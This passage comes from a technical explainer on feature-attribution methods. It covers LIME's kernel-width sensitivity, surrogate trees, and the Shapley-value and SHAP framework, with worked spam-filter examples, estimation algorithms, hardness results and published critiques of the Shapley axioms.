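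Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and counts all samples equally, whereas LIME removes each patch with probability one half and then weights the samples. Both methods approach the same scores as the number of samples grows, but GLIME-Binomial converges much faster, and Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples. This is a clear improvement at wider kernels. But stability, though necessary for a useful explanation, isn't evidence that the explanation is right. At a kernel width of 0.25, the formula removes a given patch about once in nine million draws. A few hundred samples would then almost always be copies of the intact image, and repeated runs would agree without revealing anything about the patches.

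Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability, since another seed would give a different answer. Drawing more samples is a better solution because it reduces the noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for linear models of tabular data, the scores converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), extends the analysis to the default software and to other types of model, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limiting scores for text. An analyst can check the noise by running LIME several times and comparing the results.

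A limit on the number of features can make the explanation unstable again. In the spam table, "free" and "prize" have the same score. If K is 1, LIME reports only one of them, and if it uses random samples, the word it reports can change from run to run.

### The kernel width and the features it hides

Drawing more samples doesn't settle the choice of kernel width, because the scores converge to different values for each width. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the width. If the kernel is very wide, the surrogate has to approximate the model almost everywhere, which a linear formula usually can't do. If it is very narrow, nearly all the weight falls on samples with the same on/off features as the original, and the best fit is a constant.

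The width also can't be interpreted without knowing which distance measure was used. The weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ above assumes Euclidean distance. Sokol and Flach use the same width of 0.25, but with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists of ones and zeros, and a kernel that takes the square root of the exponential. A sample missing half its patches then has a weight of about 0.5. So two analysts can both report "width 0.25" when one has fitted the formula almost entirely to the original image and the other has used the full range of samples.

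For tabular data, the choice of width can give an important feature a score of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a model with ten inputs that used only the first two, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a width of 1 and 10,000 samples, the first feature got a score of about 11.4 and the second about −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both. The eight unused features correctly got scores near zero. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's score was also zero.

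The division into bands causes this. For a linear model, a column's score is its coefficient times the difference between the column's weighted average inside the applicant's band and its weighted average outside. Suppose a bank's model predicts steadily lower risk as income rises, and the applicant earns 28,000, which is in the band from 25,000 to 40,000. The sampled incomes average 32,500 inside the band and are either 15,000 or 50,000 outside it. If the kernel is so wide that 15,000 and 50,000 have the same weight, the average outside is also 32,500, and income gets a score of zero. A narrower kernel gives more weight to 15,000, which is closer to the applicant's income, so the score is no longer zero.

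The zero is arguably correct, since being inside this band rather than outside it makes no difference on average, but few people who read a score for "income" are looking for that comparison. The difference between the averages also passes through zero as the width changes, so Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives x₂ scores of opposite sign at widths above and below 0.53. At some widths, the explanation would therefore give the wrong direction for x₂'s effect on the output.

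LIME doesn't divide text or images into bands, and the theoretical results for them are more favorable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* finds that LIME gives meaningful scores for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, a patch's score resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which average the rate of change along a path from a baseline to the image. These results describe the limit of many samples, so scores from a finite sample are still noisy.

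### Poor fits and other surrogates

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear formula may fail if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, and that the chosen features can't express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its overall brownish tint, pointing to individual patches can't explain the label.

Sokol and Flach show how a linear explanation can mislead. Inception classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. LIME divided the image into 11 patches and gave scores of about 0.41 and 0.33 to the two most important. When the researchers kept only the first patch and filled each of the others with its average colour, the probability was 77%. Keeping the second patch as well raised it to 81%, an increase of 4 percentage points rather than the 33 expected from its score. The two patches contain much of the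 same information, so adding their scores counts it twice.

The results also depended on how patches were hidden. With the hidden patches painted black instead of their average colours, the model gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 9% from the first patch alone, and its top prediction became "Siberian husky". The two scores also switched order, to 0.30 and 0.33, although both explanations used the same random sample of patches.

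Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting how well the formula fits, which exposes at least the worst cases, such as the near-constant surrogates that Tan and colleagues found. A high R² is weaker evidence, because it depends on how the analyst chose to alter and weight the inputs, and it doesn't measure how well the formula fits for changes that the kernel discounts.

Another response is to treat LIME as one option among many. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues divide surrogate methods into three parts that an analyst can choose separately: the features, the sampling and the simple model. For tables, they recommend sampling actual values near the applicant first and assigning them to bands afterwards, which removes the need for LIME's random step from a band back to a value. However, the sampling must then stay close to the applicant and still reach inputs that the original model treats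 differently. Otherwise, the simple model would have no differences in predictions to fit.

The simple model need not be linear either. The same researchers used an artificial dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents to show that a small decision tree matched a random forest's predictions near one point much more closely than a linear model did. They chose the point to make the difference visible, so the example doesn't show how often a tree does better.

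Sokol and Flach developed this idea into LIMEtree, which fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. After fitting the tree, LIMEtree takes the least altered input that ends up in each leaf, runs the original model on it, and writes the model's output into the leaf. Take a tree for the spam filter that asks first whether "free" is present and then whether "prize" is. It has three leaves:

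| Leaf | Least altered message | Output written into the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| no "free" | "prize", "meeting" | 0.20 |
| "free" but no "prize" | "free", "meeting" | 0.20 |
| both | full message | 0.80 |

The tree shows that the filter needs both words, which the linear scores of 0.3875 each do not show. Sokol and Flach call the tree's fidelity perfect, but this applies only to the one message behind each leaf. The tree gives 0.20 to the empty message and 0.80 to "free" and "prize" without "meeting", while the filter gives them 0.10 and 0.90 respectively. The tree leaves out "meeting", and a deeper tree that included it would be harder to read.

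Researchers are still working on such surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) again lists instability among LIME's problems and describes the choice of surrogate as the main focus of work on the method. Trees fit interactions better, but the analyst still has to choose the removal rule, the sampling and the weights, which determine which of the model's outputs the tree has to match.

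## Sharing out a prediction with Shapley values (SHAP)

With LIME, the analyst chooses the weights, and the division of credit follows from them. Shapley values instead start from the conditions that a fair division must meet, and the scores follow from those. Lloyd Shapley took this approach in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players, such as firms in a joint venture, can form groups and each group S earns a known amount v(S). The problem is how to divide the earnings when all the players work together. In the spam filter, the players are words, and the amount to divide is the increase of 0.70 in the spam probability.

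### Four axioms and one answer

Let D be the set of all d features, ∅ the empty set, and φᵢ(v) the score of feature i.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the whole change. | Σ φᵢ(v) = v(D) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Two features with the same effect on every set get the same score. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
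| Null player | A feature that never changes the output gets zero. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Additivity | If two value functions are added, so are the scores. | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. He stated them as three, because his first axiom combined completeness with the null player condition (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

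None of the four axioms is redundant. Leave-one-out scores fail only completeness, since they add up to 1.10 in the spam table instead of 0.70. Scoring words by adding them in one fixed order fails only symmetry. Giving every word a third of the 0.70 fails the null player axiom, because a word with no effect would also get a share. Shrinking the leave-one-out scores until they add up to 0.70 gives 0.382, 0.382 and −0.064, but this rule fails additivity. It also can't be used in the earlier example with four passages, where every leave-one-out score is zero and rescaling can't change that.

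We can see why only one rule is left by splitting v into amounts that belong to groups of words, where each amount counts only if every word in its group is present. In the spam table, the single-word amounts are 0.20 for "free", 0.20 for "prize" and −0.05 for "meeting". The pair "free" and "prize" adds 0.40, each pair with "meeting" adds −0.05, and the group of all three adds 0.05. The total is 0.70.

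We can treat the 0.40 as a game by itself. "Meeting" never affects it, so it gets nothing. "Free" and "prize" are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and completeness requires those scores to sum to 0.40, which gives each word 0.20. The same argument divides every other amount equally among its group, and additivity lets us sum the results. "Free" therefore gets 0.20 + 0.40/2 − 0.05/2 + 0.05/3 = 0.3917. The axioms determine every step, so no other rule can satisfy them all.

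An axiom about sums of games may seem irrelevant to an analyst with a single model. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value of v uniquely even if they hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of v. A subgame is a version of the same table with some features permanently absent. The group amounts above are built this way.

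### The formula and the spam table

One doesn't need to find the group amounts to compute the scores. With s as the number of features in S, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i: there are s! ways to arrange those features and (d − s − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after i. The same value can therefore be written as an average over orders π, where Pre(i, π) is the set of features that come before i:

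φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ ( v(Pre(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i, π)) )

This is close to how Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it himself, as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. For three words there are six orders:

| Order of adding | Change from "free" | Change from "prize" | Change from "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, P, M | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
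| F, M, P | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| P, F, M | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| P, M, F | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| M, F, P | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| M, P, F | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.3917 | 0.3917 | −0.0833 |

Every row adds up to 0.70, so the averages do too. The subset formula gives the same score for "free". It weights the word's effect on the empty message by 1/3, its effect on each one-word message by 1/6, and its effect on the other two words together by 1/3: 0.20/3 + 0.60/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.60/3 = 0.3917.

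The result lies between the two divisions that looked equally reasonable at the start, which gave "meeting" −0.10 and −0.05. "Meeting" lowers the probability by 0.05 in the one-third of orders where it comes first, and by 0.10 in the rest.

### From players to features

Statisticians had already used Shapley values to compare the variables in a linear regression, retraining the model on every subset of variables. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used them to explain single predictions of any classifier without retraining it. They illustrated the problem with leave-one-out using the expression "1 OR 1". Either value alone makes the expression true, so removing one changes nothing and leave-one-out gives both a score of zero.

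Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method compares all subsets of the features. To remove a feature, it averages over the feature's possible values, treating every combination as equally likely. With both values hidden, the result is 1 in three of four cases, so the average prediction is 3/4. Knowing either value raises it to 1, an increase of 1/4. Knowing both also adds only 1/4, so the pair has an interaction of −1/4, which the method splits evenly. Each value therefore gets 1/8, and the two scores add up to the increase from 3/4 to 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first defined the scores by this equal splitting and then proved that they are Shapley values.

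The name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods all explain a prediction with a formula of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

where z′ is the same list of ones and zeros as in LIME, whose surrogate has this form. So do three earlier Shapley methods, and two methods that pass credit backwards through a neural network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The methods differ only in how they choose the numbers φᵢ.

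Lundberg and Lee then required three properties. Local accuracy requires g to equal the model's output when all features are present, which is the same as completeness if φ₀ is the output for the empty set. Missingness requires a score of zero for features absent from the original input, and all six methods already had this property. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's effect on every subset stays the same or grows, the feature's score does not fall. They built on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young to show that only Shapley values have all three properties.

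Consistency also implies that a feature's score must stay the same if its effects do. Suppose someone changes the spam filter so that "meeting" adds 0.10 more to every message that contains it. The effects of "free" are the same as before, so its score must not fall. It must not rise either, because undoing the change would then lower it. Shapley values meet this requirement, since only the score for "meeting" changes, from −0.083 to 0.017. The shrunken leave-one-out scores don't, because the score for "free" rises from 0.382 to 0.400.

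Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way Shapley values do. In one story, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are 1 and 1, whereas leave-one-out gives −3 to each symptom. In the other story, three men split a prize of $1 for each question the best scorer among them got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and nothing. The most common answers of 30 participants for the first story and 52 for the second agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the axioms as a description of how people share credit in two very small cases, but it doesn't show that people who read SHAP scores understand a model better.

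Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional removal rule, but the usual software uses the marginal rule, so most published "SHAP values" are marginal.

### KernelSHAP and how its weights differ from LIME's

If LIME and Shapley values use the same linear formula, some choice of weights should make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found these weights and called the method KernelSHAP. A subset that keeps s of the d features gets the weight

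π(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. For s = 0 and s = d the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the formula must match the outputs for the empty set and the full input exactly, which guarantees completeness. The regression has no penalty for complexity and no limit on the number of features. LIME's exponential weight, by contrast, only falls as more features are removed. The table compares the two for ten features, with LIME's kernel set so that the weight halves with each removed feature, as in one of the earlier fits.

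| Features kept, of 10 | KernelSHAP weight | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0039 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0020 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0010 |

LIME gives almost no weight to an input with only one feature left, because it is far from the original. KernelSHAP gives it as much weight as an input with only one feature missing, and gives the least weight to subsets of middling size. In this sense SHAP is not a local method like LIME, since its scores depend as much on a feature's effect when nearly all the others are missing as on its effect in the intact input. KernelSHAP also has no kernel width to choose, and no choice of width in LIME would reproduce KernelSHAP's weights, because LIME's weights are never symmetric or infinite.

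For the three words, the six subsets between the empty and the full message all get a weight of 1/3. The only difference from the equally weighted fit, which gave "free" 0.3875, is therefore the exact match at both ends. By symmetry, "free" and "prize" have the same score, a, and by completeness "meeting" has 0.70 − 2a. The sum of squared errors over the six subsets is

2(a − 0.20)² + (2a − 0.75)² + (2a − 0.80)² + 2(a − 0.60)²

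It is smallest when 6a = 2.35, so a = 0.3917, the Shapley value.

### Estimating the scores from fewer runs

This regression still uses every subset of the columns, and a table with 20 columns has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. If the marginal rule averages each v(S) over 100 rows of data, the model has to run about 105 million times. At a millisecond per run, that takes 29 hours, so analysts estimate the scores instead.

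The simplest method uses the average over orders directly:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the empty set, add the features in that order, and record how much each one changes v.
3. Repeat this for m orders and average each feature's changes.

Because v(∅) and v(D) are the same for every order, each order needs only d − 1 new values. For 20 features and 1,000 orders, that makes 19,002 values of v, less than 2% of the 2^20 needed for an exact calculation. The estimates are unbiased, and they always add up to v(D) − v(∅) because the changes within each order do.

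Their typical error is σᵢ/√m, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's changes across orders. For "free" in the spam table, σ is 0.209, so 100 random orders give an error of about 0.021, and an error of 0.01 would take 437 orders. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The formula doesn't contain the number of features, d, so if the changes vary about as much in a larger table, the number of runs needed for a given error grows in proportion to d rather than exponentially.

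Averaging over rows can also take less computation. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey of 24 methods, that marginal Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values for each row used as a fixed baseline. We can therefore draw a new random row with each order instead of doing 100 runs for each v(S), although this makes σ larger.

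Antithetic sampling reduces the error by following each random order forwards and then backwards. For "free", the order F, P, M gives 0.20 and its reverse gives 0.60, with an average of 0.40. The other two pairs of orders average 0.40 and 0.375. With 50 such pairs the error is about 0.0017, twelve times smaller than with 100 independent orders. The error falls this much because a feature that comes after "free" in one order comes before it in the other, so "free" receives exactly half of each two-feature interaction it takes part in, as Shapley values require. Only interactions among three or more features still cause errors, and the spam filter has just one, of 0.05. The error would fall less for a model with strong interactions among many features.

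KernelSHAP can also work from a sample. The analyst draws subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights, runs the model on them and fits the linear formula to the results. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, proves that if v is linear, the fit is exact once the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine the coefficients. Permutation sampling is exact after one order when v is linear.

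In their original experiments, on decision trees with 10 and 100 features, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than sampling each feature's changes separately. In a later survey, Chen and colleagues explained one prediction from each of three boosted tree models and compared the estimates with exact scores. KernelSHAP with antithetic pairs converged fastest for the models with 10 and 79 features. But for the model with 280 features, the best methods sampled each feature separately and used more runs for the features whose changes varied most.

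Such adaptive sampling needs about twice as many runs per recorded change, but it soon stops using them on columns that don't affect the prediction. To test this explanation, the researchers added 100 useless columns to the smallest dataset. All methods slowed down, and the adaptive ones slowed down least. When each feature is sampled separately, the estimates no longer add up exactly, but an analyst can spread the gap evenly over the features, which never moves the scores further from the true ones. The comparison used only one prediction per model, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking, but the test with added columns makes the explanation for the reversal fairly convincing.

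KernelSHAP can waste draws by sampling the same subsets repeatedly. With ten features, the 20 subsets that keep exactly one or exactly nine features carry 39% of the total weight, leaving out the two subsets with infinite weight. If an analyst draws 100 subsets with replacement, about 39 draws fall on these 20, and the repeats add no new information. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) proposes drawing the subsets without replacement. Statistical methods for finite populations then estimate how far off each score might be, which helps analysts decide whether two features really differ.

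Someone who needs explanations for thousands of inputs can also train a second neural network to predict the scores in one run. FastSHAP does this, using the KernelSHAP regression as its training objective. Most of the computation then happens during training, before the first explanation, but the network's scores for a given input aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, computes exact scores for decision trees under the marginal rule, without sampling. Its running time is proportional to the size of the tree and the number of rows used as baselines.

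The method treats each leaf as a separate game. For one input and one baseline, a mixture of the two reaches a given leaf only if the features in one group, A, have the input's values and those in another group, B, have the baseline's. The groups have a and b members, and the leaf's output is c. A feature in A adds c only in orders where it comes after the rest of A and before all of B, so it gets c · (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)!. By the same reasoning, a feature in B gets −c · a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)!.

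The small tree that imitated the spam filter in the section on LIME has three leaves. The input is the full message and the baseline is the empty one:

| Leaf | Output c | A | B | Score for "free" | Score for "prize" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no "free" | 0.20 | – | free | −0.20 | 0 |
| "free" but no "prize" | 0.20 | free | prize | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| both | 0.80 | free, prize | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
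| Total | | | | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The totals add up to 0.60, the difference between the tree's outputs of 0.80 and 0.20. The amount of computation saved grows with the number of features, because each leaf involves only the features on its path. If a forest or boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees, the analyst can explain each tree separately and add the scores, because Shapley values are additive.

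A second version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, approximates the scores given by the conditional rule and needs no baseline rows. When a tree tests a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Its running time is proportional to L·H² for a tree with L leaves and depth H.

The algorithm misses correlations that the tree's structure doesn't reflect. In the earlier loan model, which ignores the payslip, suppose only the payslip is known. The algorithm takes both branches at "employed" and returns 0.5, whereas the true conditional value is 1. The payslip then gets a score of zero, the same as under the marginal rule.

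### Where exact computation is out of reach

A better algorithm is very unlikely to remove this error. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that computing exact scores is #P-hard when the conditional averages come from an actual dataset, even for a model that only returns the value of one column. #P-hard problems are at least as difficult as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known algorithm solves them in a running time that stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

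Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that if the features are independent, computing the scores is only about as hard as computing the model's average output. Shapley's formula gives all subsets of the same size the same weight, so one needs only the total of v(S) for each size. One can find these totals by shifting the probability of every feature towards its actual value by the same amount and computing the model's new average output. Each shift gives one linear equation for the totals, and a modest number of different shifts is enough to solve for all of them. The average output is easy to compute for linear regressions, decision trees and sums of trees, so Shapley values are also easy to compute for these models.

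For logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, the average predicted probability and the Shapley values that explain the probability are both #P-hard to compute, even if every combination of inputs is equally likely. The log-odds, however, are a linear function of the inputs. If the analyst explains them instead, each feature's Shapley value is again its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which takes one multiplication per feature.

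*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to other removal rules. For decision trees, linear regressions and sums of trees, marginal scores stay easy to compute even when the features depend on one another in fairly general ways, while conditional scores become intractable. Marginal scores are also hard to compute for a forest that classifies by majority vote, because the vote is not a sum and additivity no longer helps. For neural networks, Shapley values are hard to compute even with a single fixed baseline, the simplest removal rule.

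*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) examines binarised networks, in which the internal numbers can take only two values. Exact SHAP scores can feasibly be computed for these networks if both the width of the layers and the number of connections are bounded, but limiting only the number of layers is not enough.

These theorems concern computing exact scores in the worst case. Permutation sampling can still estimate the scores, since it only requires running the model on chosen subsets of features. Its error depends on how much a feature's effect varies with the order in which features are added. In practice, Shapley values for a large neural network are therefore estimates, and two features can't be ranked if their scores differ by less than the sampling error.

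## Do the Shapley axioms justify Shapley explanations?

Papers that use SHAP often justify it with Shapley's theorem that only one division satisfies all four axioms. But the theorem is about games. To reach a conclusion about explanations, one needs three premises:

1. An explanation of a prediction should divide the output among the features.
2. A good division satisfies the four axioms.
3. The model determines the game, which means the value v(S) for every set of features.

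If all three are true, Shapley values are the right explanation. The theorem proves none of them, and critics have disputed each one.

### Dividing an output and explaining it

People who ask for an explanation often want to know what to change. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that dividing a model's output among its features doesn't show this. Their example is the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose single feature x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, which is the model's maximum, so any change to x would lower it. Because the average output is 0, x has a Shapley value of 2. Seeing a positive value for an above-average x, this person might conclude that a higher x would be better still.

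Choosing a suitable baseline helps to some extent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest explaining a refused loan against a baseline with the same age as the applicant. Age then gets a score of zero, and only things the applicant can change get a share of the total. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value still averages the effect of changing one feature with many other effects. In the spam filter, for example, "free" has a score of 0.39, but deleting it lowers the probability of spam by 0.60.

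People also want to know which conditions were necessary for an outcome and which were sufficient. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about a species of beetle that grows long wings if it has at least one of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because no beetle grows them without it, while either mutation can replace the other. If we compare a beetle that has one mutation with a beetle that has neither and lives at another temperature, the temperature and the mutation each get a Shapley value of 0.5. If the first beetle has both mutations instead, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The second ranking matches the human preference, but a reader can't tell from the numbers that the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was.

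A defender can accept all of this and reply that a division answers a different question, namely how much each feature contributed to the difference between this output and the average one. This is a reasonable question, though Kumar and colleagues point out that the average may be an output that no real case has and nobody expected. The reply defends the first premise only for readers who want to know about that difference.

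### Additivity and completeness

Additivity makes sense for payments. If two firms cooperate on two projects, each should receive the same total whether they settle the accounts separately or together. Additivity is harder to justify for explanations. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein, who in their game theory textbook call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null player axiom.

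Some models are sums, and additivity lets an analyst explain a forest tree by tree, an advantage that *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) mentions. Sundararajan and Najmi add that any attribution forces a linear description onto a model, so it should at least preserve the linear structure the model already has.

Dropping additivity also allows some poor rules. Kumar and colleagues describe one that satisfies the other three axioms by giving zero to features with no effect and dividing the total equally among the rest. In the spam filter, it gives each word 0.233, including "meeting", which lowers the probability. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for meaningful scores on a linear model, but they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some other models. For example, if a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero, and their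 values are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets 6.67. There is a case for equal credit here, though, because replacing any one factor with its average makes the product zero.

A defender can also replace additivity with Lundberg and Lee's consistency requirement, which is easier to motivate for explanations. But Lundberg and Lee were wrong that only Shapley values satisfy consistency, local accuracy and missingness. Adding the spam filter's words in one fixed order, and crediting each word with the change in the filter's output, also satisfies all three, but it can give two interchangeable words different credit. Sundararajan and Najmi published a counterexample of this kind. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) proves the corrected theorem, which adds symmetry as a requirement.

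Completeness is open to doubt for a different reason. Partners in a joint venture have to distribute all the money, but a spam probability doesn't have to be divided up among the words. The Banzhaf value, which appeared earlier as LIME's equally weighted fit, satisfies the other three axioms but not completeness. Someone who only wants to rank the words hardly needs completeness.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, take the opposite view. They consider completeness the one essential axiom, because it ties the scores to the quantity the analyst wants to explain, and they find little support for the others in this setting. But many rules satisfy completeness. For example, an analyst can average a feature's effects over the orders with unequal probabilities, or divide the amount that belongs to each group of features unequally among its members.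 Shapley values are the special case in which all orders count equally, or all members of a group get equal shares.

Other complete rules can have practical advantages. Il Idrissi and colleagues divide the variance of a model's output, rather than a single prediction, among three features. The model adds X₁ and X₂, which are independent, and ignores X₃, which is correlated with X₁. With a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley shares are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the unused feature gets a fifth of the total. A rule based on proportional shares gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0. An analyst who wants to find unused features has a good reason to prefer the proportional rule, even though it is not additive.

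### One model, many games

A model has an output for every complete input, but a game also needs a value for every incomplete one. Sundararajan and Najmi's model f(x, y) = y² shows how much depends on the way the analyst fills this gap. The model ignores x. Nearly all the data are split evenly between the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), which makes the average output 2.5. There is also one extremely rare input, (5, 5), with an output of 25. Here are four possible games for explaining it:

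| Removal rule | v(none) | v(x) | v(y) | v(both) | Score for x | Score for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Baseline (1, 2) | 4 | 4 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 21 |

Each row satisfies all four axioms. Under the conditional rule, x gets half the credit, as the payslip did in the earlier loan model. The feature x is not a null player in that game, since adding it raises v from 2.5 to 25. The null player axiom is about v, so it doesn't guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets zero credit.

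Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten features, but the other seven also got nonzero conditional scores. They estimated the conditional averages from patients with exactly matching values. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data makes every value unique, so any single feature identifies the patient and all ten features get the same score. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

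The choice of which model output to explain also changes the game. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) considers models such as logistic regression, which can give log-odds, a probability or a yes/no decision. Suppose the spam filter blocks any message with a spam probability above 0.5. "Meeting" never changes that decision, so its Shapley value is zero if we explain the decision. Its value is about a fifth the size of the value for "free" if we explain the probability, and about a third if we explain the log-odds.

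The analyst also chooses which features count as players, and this choice affects the scores. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 only when features A and B are both known, so each scores 0.5. If the data also contain a column C that is an exact copy of B, the conditional rule gives 2/3 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. Kumar and colleagues, who derived this effect, note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers.

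Sundararajan and Najmi respond by stating the axioms for the model instead of the game, and they add two requirements. Changing a feature's units, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the scores. If the output never falls when a feature rises, a higher value of that feature must not get a lower score. Under some technical conditions, only Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy all the axioms and both added requirements.

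This removes much of the ambiguity, but a different list of axioms leads to a different method. If we replace the last requirement with proportionality, integrated gradients is the only method left. Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), the output is 216. Shapley values with a baseline of zero divide it into 170 and 46, and integrated gradients into 180 and 36. Neither theorem determines which baseline to use.

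Il Idrissi and colleagues regard the value function as the most important choice in feature attribution and describe recent theory that could guide it. They use the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. If the correlation is 0.5 and the input is (1, 2), the conditional Shapley values are 0.75 and 3.75. The value function from the newer theory gives 2 and 3, because each feature gets its own term plus half of the product. These scores reflect the model's formula better, but in this example a fixed baseline of zero gives the same scores with much simpler mathematics.

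### Irrelevant features with high scores

In a series of papers that began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

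Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a very small example, with two yes/no features and four equally likely inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 0 if we fix nothing, 1 if we fix x₁, 2 if we fix x₂ and 1 if we fix both. Fixing x₁ first changes the average by 1, and fixing it second changes it by −1, so its Shapley value is 0. For x₂, the changes are 2 and 0, so its Shapley value is 1 even though it is irrelevant.

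To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features with a yes/no output. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all for some input. The problem is rarer when counted by input. Of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, at most a tenth show the milder case and 0.16% show the more extreme one. These rates may not hold for trained models, which are not random truth tables. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings occur for functions with any number of variables, but leaves open which functions produce them. Létoffé and colleagues also built continuous examples, so the problem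 isn't limited to models with a few separate output values.

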